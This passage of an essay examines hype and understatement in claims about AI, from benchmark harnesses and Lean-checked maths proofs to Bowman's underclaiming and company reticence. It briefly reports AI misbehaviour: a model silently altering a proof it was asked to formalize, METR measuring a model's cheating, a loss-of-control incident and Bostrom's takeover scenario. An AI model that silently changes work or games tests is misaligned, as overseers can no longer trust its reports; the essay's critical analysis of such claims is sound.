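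A true number can also mislead when the speaker leaves out context, as Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 did when quoted without mention of its harness. A subtler example is the result by its model Claude that Anthropic published in August 2026, which bore on the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Claude's result concerned the percentage of these zeros that mathematicians can prove to lie on the line. Scientific American explained that even reaching 100% would not settle the hypothesis, though readers might naturally assume it would.

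A result about 100% of the zeros can leave the Riemann hypothesis unproven because there are infinitely many zeros. For comparison, only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are perfect squares, or 0.1%, and the share shrinks towards zero as the range grows. In this sense 100% of whole numbers are not squares, although there are infinitely many squares. There could likewise be exceptions among the zeros even when the percentage is 100, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false. A headline that gave only the percentage would have misled nearly everyone who read it, even though the figure was accurate. Anthropic avoided this by writing that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself".

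### From the result to the overstatement

Some hype is outright fraud. Thais mentions the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet and wanted to use the result in its marketing. Regulators can penalise such false claims. But most hype starts from something real and exaggerates it at an identifiable step.

Overstatement can begin with a program's name. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer writes a routine and labels it UNDERSTAND because he hopes it will understand, but he and his readers soon take the label as a description of what the routine does. McDermott suggested giving it a meaningless label such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver,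 an early program that solved puzzles, had by itself caused a lot of needless excitement.

Verbs can have the same effect. In its August post, Anthropic wrote that Claude "volunteered to write its findings up as a paper". People could observe that the model had produced text offering to do so, but "volunteered" also implies something like a will. The post was more careful in describing the mathematics than in describing the model. Prose that avoided every such word would be nearly unreadable, but McDermott's trick helps identify the harmless cases: if a claim about a model's "reasoning" is just as impressive when one writes "intermediate text" instead, the word is not inflating the claim.

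Benchmarks have wishful names too. The "LU" in MMLU stands for "language understanding", so even someone who reports the score accurately has to use "understanding", the word that Thais objects to. This makes it easy to present a narrow test as a general ability.

The best-studied case is machine translation. In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human raters' scores for the machine's translations and for a person's. The raters judged one sentence at a time. The title was fairly precise, since it gave the two languages, the direction and the type of text, but anyone who remembered only "human parity in translation" would miss those limits.

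Two groups of researchers then re-examined the result. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, which tends to make sentences simpler and easier to translate back. When Toral's group used only text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine's. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk found that professional translators preferred the human version more strongly when they compared whole documents than when they compared isolated sentences. A rater who sees only one sentence can't notice, for example, that a company's name changes from one paragraph to the next.

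Microsoft's researchers had released their translations, which made such checks possible, and their measurement was probably sound for what it measured. But the word "parity" overstated the result. A test may find no difference because it is too weak to detect one, and this test compared individual sentences, while people who need a translation usually need the whole text.

Claims can also overstate how new a result is. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. By marking a problem "open" on his site, he meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he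 had missed. Weil deleted the post.

Weil had taken "open on this list" to mean "unsolved by anyone", and then read "found a solution" as "solved". A literature search would have revealed the mistake, and the model had just done one. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and a post that claimed only that would have been accurate and still quite impressive. OpenAI's later, stronger result doesn't make the October 2025 post any better supported. In May 2026, the company announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model.

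Overstatements about autonomy are the hardest to spot, because the reader never hears about the work that people did. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A reader can't tell from the modest verb "helped" whether the model supplied the central idea or the last step of a long project.

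Thais gives an older example, DeepMind's 2017 paper about a Go program that worked "without human knowledge". She objects that people who understood the game had built the whole system. DeepMind could reply that the phrase was a technical way of saying that the program learned without records of human games. Specialists would have understood it that way, but the general public had no reason to.

Near the top of its announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, OpenAI describes the proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system". That phrase leaves out the role of OpenAI's staff, which the company explains further down. The staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents and also set them easier problems. When about 100 agents solved one of these, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from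 the other Millennium problems and showed them the solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others, and they switched to a further trained version of the model along the way. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* acknowledges both the agents' autonomy and the human guidance in the phrase "autonomous AI agents under their direction". The guidance does not diminish the model's achievement, since nobody at OpenAI gave it the proof. But to support a claim that the agents could have done it alone, OpenAI would have to report a successful run without the later guidance, and its post does not mention one.

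The role of human work from outside the company is also disputed, and no public evidence settles the question. Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Alpöge, told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that he believes OpenAI had been tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denies seeing any of their work before they published it. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but cannot rule this out.

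### Proofs that came before the checks

Thais's standard should be easiest to apply in mathematics, because a proof is exactly the kind of theoretical support she asks for. But a proof gives a claim very little support until someone else has checked it. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their staff announced results faster than mathematicians could read them, so the claims have to be judged partly by what outsiders could check when each result was announced.

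Much depended on Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. If the code compiles without gaps or additional assumptions, the theorem is proved. People then only need to check that it is the theorem they care about.

OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on a call with reporters on 8 September. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) treated it as a claim without evidence, while Quanta's headline about the same day's events presented it as settled. Stan's objection was reasonable while reporters had only the call to go on, but OpenAI's post of that date offers a written proof and Lean code.

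The official problem has four versions, and settling any one of them is enough. OpenAI claimed to have settled versions "C" and "D". It says its system constructed a fluid that starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth outside force and reaches unlimited speed in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. About 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. The opening line, "We're sharing a solution", was a strong claim, but the Lean code was enough to support it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code had compiled and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct.

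The written proof is in a worse state. Gómez-Serrano said that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans", and other mathematicians told NPR that it was close to unreadable. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) showed that the Lean code also doesn't match the written proof. One estimate claimed in the written proof uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. In another place, both the estimate and the argument for it are different.

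Anyone who takes compiled Lean code as confirmation of a written proof may be trusting a wrong argument. In one example, Astra was given a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked to put that argument into Lean. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof said that it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the false version gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. Astra corrected the factors without saying so and returned code that compiled.

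OpenAI's code repository goes too far when it presents the Lean files as formalizations of the results in the paper. The claim about fluids still stands. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That argument concerns all possible texts, however, and does not stop people from comparing one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

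On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. The number 722 is therefore a count of documents, not solved problems. More than six weeks later, Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* said that confirming the solutions could still take some time. OpenAI's warning makes the release less of an overstatement than the Erdős post, although the volume of manuscripts left most of the checking to other people.

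OpenAI was more secretive about another Millennium problem. On 26 October it said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematical foundations. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. OpenAI may well have had good evidence, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it did. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London three days later complained that such secrecy risked creating an illusion of progress, according to Hindustan Times.

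On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Its members had checked that the code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the result covers only the first half of the Millennium problem. The other half, known as the mass gap, remains open, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that it is "pretty far off". A headline announcing that Yang–Mills had been solved would therefore still be hype, although the claim to have proved the first half seems sound.

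### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's claim in November was much larger than any of these, and he worded it more cautiously. On 20 November he posted a four-page note on his personal website that said, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis." Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* quotes this line. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

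The note is also unusually frank about who did what. Alpöge chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He credited Claude with crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

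Outsiders checked the code within a day. A joint statement on the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) page applies four criteria that a mathematics blog had published eight days before the claim, so nobody had tailored them to it:

1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
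2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent comparison tools confirmed the match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

The third criterion settles the most obvious worry, that the files might prove something easier than the famous problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed that the formal statement matched the real problem, but the joint statement shows that outsiders had confirmed it by 21 November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Understanding AI points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checking programs had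 unnoticed bugs at the same time. According to Engadget, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his certainty at "98 or 99 percent".

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize. The listing therefore reflects this procedure and does not indicate a flaw in the proof. The checked files also cover a more general version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every broader conjecture that shares the name.

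Alpöge's claim was not hype, judged by the support it had at the time. He said that he believed he had a proof, and he released what others needed to check it. If the 17 million lines of code explain nothing, that is a good reason to want more than Lean code, but it doesn't count against the claim that the theorem is true. Many mathematicians do feel that an explanation was the point of the problem. Maynard made that complaint about Navier–Stokes when he told NPR that the aim had been "the human understanding behind it".

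On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a second result, that a fluid can reach infinite speed even with no outside force. This would be stronger than OpenAI's theorem, but it has much less support so far because the proof relies on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it. It would be a mistake to treat the two announcements as equally well supported because they came from the same person on the same day.

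A proof also supports only the theorem it proves. When Musk responded to the news about Riemann by declaring that superintelligence had arrived, he treated a result in one field as proof of superiority in nearly all of them. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale in September, when it ended its Navier–Stokes post by saying it believed that "we are now in the next period of AI progress" and presented the proof as further evidence. Lean can check a proof about fluids, but it can't check whether AI has entered a new period, because "period" has no formal definition.

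### Criti-hype

Critics can overstate too. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the seller's account of how powerful a technology is but calls it dangerous instead of wonderful. For example, a company claims that its software can steer voters, and a critic warns that this ability threatens democracy. The warning makes the company's claim more credible because the critic seems hostile to the company, although neither of them has tested the software.

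Raji and colleagues illustrate Vinsel's point with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy whose psychological profiles of voters caused alarm around the world. The product was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores. Critics had worried about an ability that hardly existed, which distracted from the plainer complaint that the firm was selling something that did not work.

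Vinsel calls such fears "wishful worries", because they can come true only if the technology works. Raji and colleagues found the same assumption, that the technology works, throughout AI policy. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, mostly checked whether it selected enough people from protected groups and seldom asked whether it could predict who would be good at the job. If it cannot, employers should not be using it, even if its mistakes are distributed fairly.

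In 2022 Raji and colleagues also counted the fear of losing control of an AI system among the "extremely premature" ones. That was defensible for the systems of the time, but it is now hard to defend as a general judgment, because people who warn about loss of control can cite a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face.

The best reply to the charge of criti-hype is that some warnings rest on tests by people who don't sell the product. METR, for instance, ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself to find out how often the model cheated, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's account. Raji and colleagues were asking for this kind of evidence of what a system actually does. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, but a report that a model cheats is unlikely to help sell it.

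Whether a warning is criti-hype therefore depends on where the critic got the evidence. A critic who cites only a company's launch post, or an executive's remark that the next model frightens him, has no evidence independent of the seller, even though the remark is alarming.

Many warnings mix the two kinds of support. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Outsiders checked the code, so the claim that the system can prove the theorem does not depend on Anthropic's word, and Vinsel's objection does not apply to it. The comparison with uranium needs more support, because uranium at a known level of enrichment has known uses, whereas nobody has established what else a system can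 do if it can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model might solve the hardest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding. Some of the Riemann hypothesis's symbolic weight comes from a scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a machine told to prove it converts the solar system into computing hardware. That scenario is about what a machine might do to achieve a goal, and a correct proof reveals little about that. We would learn much more about whether Yudkowsky is right from tests of how the same model behaves on long tasks outside mathematics, run by people who do not work for Anthropic.

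## Understatement: do researchers and companies say less than they know?

Understatement, the counterpart of hype, gets much less attention. An understatement is a claim that implies AI systems are less capable than the available evidence shows. People who suspect academics or AI companies of understatement often confuse it with three other things. Suppose a company has an unreleased model that completes 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, while the best model on the market completes 30.

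| What the company does | Example | Does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| States its uncertainty | "60%, give or take 10 points" | No. With only 100 tasks, chance alone produces a margin of about that size |
| Keeps silent | It publishes nothing about the new model | Not by itself, though outsiders will assume that 30% is the best anyone can do |
| Words its claim cautiously | "It may be able to complete more than half" | Hardly. The statement is true but a little weaker than the evidence |
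| Understates | "AI completes fewer than a third of such tasks" | Yes. The company knows of a model that completes twice as many |

Who is speaking also matters. A professor who has seen only the public model could say in good faith that AI completes fewer than a third of the tasks. She would be wrong, but she would not be saying less than she knows, as the company would be if it made the same claim.

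### Bowman's account of underclaiming

Samuel Bowman gave the first systematic account of the problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He was then a researcher in natural language processing (programs that handle text) at New York University, and later joined Anthropic. Bowman accepted that hype was real and harmful, but he thought that researchers who were tired of it had begun to claim more weakness than their results supported. He defined underclaiming as making scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are. Unlike overclaiming, which is usually about people's own methods, underclaiming often concerns methods that already exist.

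His best example is an attack on programs that answer questions about a paragraph of text. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a sentence to each paragraph that looked like an answer but wasn't. If a question asked which quarterback wore a certain number in one Super Bowl, the added sentence might name a different player in an invented game. The additions fooled the programs but not people. The best program in the study, ReasoNet, fell from 81 to 39 on F1, a 0–100 score for how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

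When other researchers tried the attack on XLNet, a model from 2019, its score fell from 89 to 69. This 20-point drop still shows a serious weakness, but it is about half the earlier drop of 42 points. Yet Bowman found an award-winning paper from 2020 that cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and several other papers made similar statements.

The same thing happens less visibly when researchers analyse old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a major conference in 2021. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google released in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Anyone who reviewed this literature would have compared the successes of the newest systems with the failures of much older ones. On one set of common-sense questions,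 BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%. The two models are similar enough that the researchers could probably have tested DeBERTa with little extra work.

A third type of underclaiming applies a theoretical argument too broadly. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bowman considers this sound if "meaning" is the relation between language and something outside it. But on that definition, a program could translate perfectly without learning meaning, so the argument can't be used to predict how well a program will perform. Other researchers cited it as if it could. One pair used it to motivate a new training technique, but their model still learned only from text, so the technique could not have addressed the problem Bender and Koller described.

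The last type concerns tests that people build by searching for questions a model gets wrong. Even a model that answers 99% of questions correctly will score 0% on a test made up of 1,000 questions it got wrong. Test writers could do the same to careful people, because annotators often disagree over matters of judgement. These tests can help improve a model, but Bowman calls their absolute scores meaningless as measures of ability. He found papers that quoted the scores without mentioning how the tests were built.

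Bowman's cases show that underclaiming happens, including in respected work, but not how common it was, because he chose most of them himself and his one random sample contained ten papers. He also knew of no results for the best models of 2021 on Jia and Liang's attack, so his view that those models would do even better was an inference, though a reasonable one.

Bowman gives two arguments that underclaiming does harm, the first of which is about the present. Researchers who worry about biased software may be tempted to stress that it doesn't work, in the hope that companies will stop using it. But software can be useful to the company that runs it and still harm other people. If an employer sees that a program saves him time and then hears from researchers that it understands nothing, he has little reason to believe their next claim, that it discriminates against applicants. Testing products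 would address both Bowman's complaint that critics assume they don't work and Raji and colleagues' complaint that auditors assumed they did.

Bowman also argues that society can hardly prepare for the effects of further progress without a clear picture of what systems can already do, and that researchers who deny there has been progress will struggle to persuade governments to act. He expected upheavals in fields such as education, medicine and law, and more effective mass surveillance. Both of his arguments are plausible, but he offers no data on whether employers or governments react in this way.

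As a remedy, Bowman wants reviewers to demand the same evidence for negative claims as for positive ones. He proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should make three things clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models;
3. whether someone set up the test to trick that model or a similar one.

He proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers usually check that a new model can still do what the old one did, but hardly anyone checks whether it still has the same failures. He also recommends tools for rerunning an old analysis on a new model, better forecasts of what larger models will do, and better benchmarks. He writes that it is rational to distrust an impressive score when earlier ones were usually followed by disappointment.

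An updated rule would need a fourth item, the harness. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, the older model's ARC-AGI-3 score came from a more restrictive harness than the new model's. This understated what the older model could do, which hyped the new one by making it look better in comparison.

### Old models in new papers

Bowman's evidence concerns systems that are now obsolete, but the delay he described still occurs. In February 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a randomised study of whether chatbots help the public identify medical conditions. Nearly 1,300 people in Britain took part, and the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. GPT-4o was 21 months old when the article appeared, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT the same month.

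On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 35%. The study is therefore better evidence about how people and chatbots communicate than about chatbots' medical knowledge, and a stronger model might not fix the communication problem. The study also named the models it tested, as Bowman's rule requires. Even so, a journalist who cited it in 2026 to report that "AI chatbots" can't help patients would be relying on evidence from 2024.

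METR's trial of AI programming tools, published in July 2025, became outdated even faster. Sixteen experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they had expected it to save them time. By February 2026, METR thought developers had probably become faster with newer tools, but it could not measure this well because many withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The 2025 result was sound, but citing it today as proof that AI slows programmers down repeats the mistake Bowman found in papers about Jia and Liang.

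These are two examples, and nobody seems to have repeated his count with recent conference papers. It is also unclear whether the delay has shortened since 2021. Even if it has, a one-year delay now spans more progress than it did then.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, probably the most widely discussed negative result about language models in recent years. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles, making each one harder step by step. On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder versions the reasoning models were ahead, and beyond a certain point both kinds scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle barely helped.

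The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. The models had to write out every move.

Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's model Claude as an author. He made three objections:

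1. The longest solutions would not fit into the space the models had for their answers.
2. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, have no solution, and Apple's team had counted these as failures.
3. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, they managed it.

His objection about the river puzzle is correct, because with six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules. A Spanish group led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela later reran the experiment with only solvable versions and found that reasoning models could solve puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

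The objection about space is right for 15 disks but not for 10. The 1,023 moves needed for 10 disks fit easily, yet the models were already failing at around 8 disks, and the Spanish group found the same. Lawsen later said that he wrote the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Textbooks have printed the program for decades, so a model may have memorised it.

A small, steady error rate can produce a sudden collapse like this one when the test accepts only perfect solutions. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve a 10-disk puzzle about 36% of the time and a 15-disk puzzle practically never. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which remains Apple's most interesting finding.

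Marcus, who welcomed the paper, thought the replies missed the point, because a machine that is supposed to be generally intelligent should be able to carry out a simple procedure that computers mastered long ago. That is a fair argument against calling these models AGI, but it doesn't support the paper's title, "The Illusion of Thinking". The experiment showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when they carried out long procedures without tools. People make such mistakes too, and nobody concludes that their thinking is an illusion. Apple's team did not test people on the same puzzles for comparison.

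Only part of the paper was therefore an understatement. The Tower of Hanoi results hold up, but the hardest river-crossing results do not, and the title claims more than either could support. The paper tested models that were only a few months old, so it largely avoided the delay that worried Bowman. People who cite it as evidence about the models of late 2026 do not avoid that delay.

### Reticence in climate science

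Climate researchers had a similar debate about whether their field was too cautious. In 2007 James Hansen argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that his colleagues were more worried about the ice sheets than they would say in public. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had projected in its latest report at the time that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any rapid change in ice-sheet flow, because the models could not represent it.

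Leaving something out of a total because nobody can measure it has the same effect as assuming it is zero. Hansen illustrated how much this could matter. If the ice sheets added one centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that amount doubled every decade, the total by 2095 would be about five metres. He did not present this as a forecast, but he thought ice loss was more likely to grow this way than linearly.

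He gave several reasons for the reticence. Science rewards doubt and caveats, and he had the impression that researchers who played down the danger did better at getting funding. He also thought that scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about warning too late, because the embarrassment comes sooner.

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared earlier climate predictions with what had happened since, in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* They found that the IPCC had underestimated several important changes and had overestimated less often. For example, satellites measured sea level rising by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate had been less than 2. The researchers attributed this mostly to the values of science itself. Scientists prize restraint and dispassion, so they find a dramatic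 result less credible than a dull one and ask for more evidence before accepting it. This would bias their conclusions even if nobody pressured them.

The explanation also fits academics who study AI quite well. Bowman describes researchers who thought modest claims were safe because they were modest, and reviewers who checked those claims less carefully for the same reason. But the comparison with climate scientists fails for companies, which sell what they study. An AI company can raise money by making a dramatic claim, so its staff have an incentive to overstate. Brysse and her colleagues could also check predictions against public satellite and tide gauge data. An AI company usually owns both the model and the measurements, so if it understates an ability, outsiders may not find out for months.

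### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserves this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

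Reuters wrote in its headline that OpenAI "flags possible critical cybersecurity risk", which sounds like an alarm. Help Net Security wrote that the company "locks down Astra", which makes the same announcement sound like a precaution. The announcement can be read either way because "possible" doesn't indicate how likely the danger is. A company could honestly use the word whether it thought the chance was 2% or 70%.

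A company's ability to rule out a danger also depends on how thoroughly it has tested its model. Suppose a model tries 30 times to break into a well-protected system and fails every time. That rules out a success rate above about 10%, with 95% confidence. After 300 failures in a row, that upper limit falls to about 1%. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts could expect to succeed even at a 1% rate, so a company may be unable to rule out a serious danger even though its model has never succeeded in testing.

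The phrase "cannot rule out" is more natural in a safety policy than in a news story, because in a policy it explains why a company is taking a precaution and does not estimate what a model can do. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a model is still in development, so the company has to act before it is certain. Anthropic reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

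OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after its statement of 7 August. This doesn't prove that the August wording was an understatement, because that depends on the evidence OpenAI had at the time, just as a claim is hype only if it went beyond the evidence available when it was made. If most of the company's specialists already thought on 7 August that Astra had crossed the line, it would have been honest for OpenAI to say "probably".

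The IPCC used the phrase more informatively in 2021. It wrote that sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, but it also gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for that case, so readers could see that two metres was an extreme outcome. A company can do the same by publishing the number of attempts its model made and how many succeeded.

### Forecasters and academics

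The claim that AI progress is generally understated needs different evidence for different groups. There is good evidence that experts who make forecasts have underestimated it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people with an excellent record in general forecasting gave 2.3%. An AI system did so in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

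But these experts said what they believed. They were wrong, and they had no access to what the companies knew. The finding is a reason to expect benchmark gains sooner than they forecast. It is less relevant to their forecasts for the economy, because benchmarks can rise quickly while daily work changes slowly.

Other forecasters ran ahead of events. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It was never quite the group's central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of its authors, suggested treating it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four times out of five, events would be slower. The group has since changed its mind in both directions:

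| Date | What the group or its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028, though 2027 is his single most likely year |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes about 3 to 5 years later than in the group's earlier model |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates than in its previous update |
| November 2026 | An AI that replaces all human AI researchers at a company arrives in 2027 |

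The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributed much of the December delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Around then, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

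Even that grade may have been generous. Second Thoughts objected that it mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The scenario's authors themselves estimated that AI had sped up work by only 17% as much as they had predicted for that point. One of them replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen from 80% of the predicted level to above it.

Forecasters then went from overestimating progress to underestimating it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put the company five months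 ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance.

Timidity alone would not explain why a group known for its bold forecasts made this mistake. Its record looks more like that of people trying to follow something hard to measure. The November revision also depends heavily on one report, whose central estimate METR itself described as very uncertain.

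### Company researchers

Researchers inside the companies know things that the public does not. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined. The company finished training them in July, in August and September, and in September and October, and none was public when METR reported on 5 November. The oldest had therefore gone unreleased for more than three months. A delay of the same length conceals more as progress speeds up. At twice the historical rate of improvement, this one covers what used to be more than six months of progress.

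Because of this gap, someone who measures only released models and reports no acceleration at Anthropic would unknowingly understate progress.

Anthropic has been fairly open about withholding information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Withholding information is much less misleading when a company discloses that it is doing so, because readers can allow for the gaps.

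A sentence in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research at the company significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

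The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and no available method can measure research speed that finely. Anthropic acknowledged in private that this was a close call, but its public sentence leaves out that uncertainty and reports the result as fact, which makes it a small understatement.

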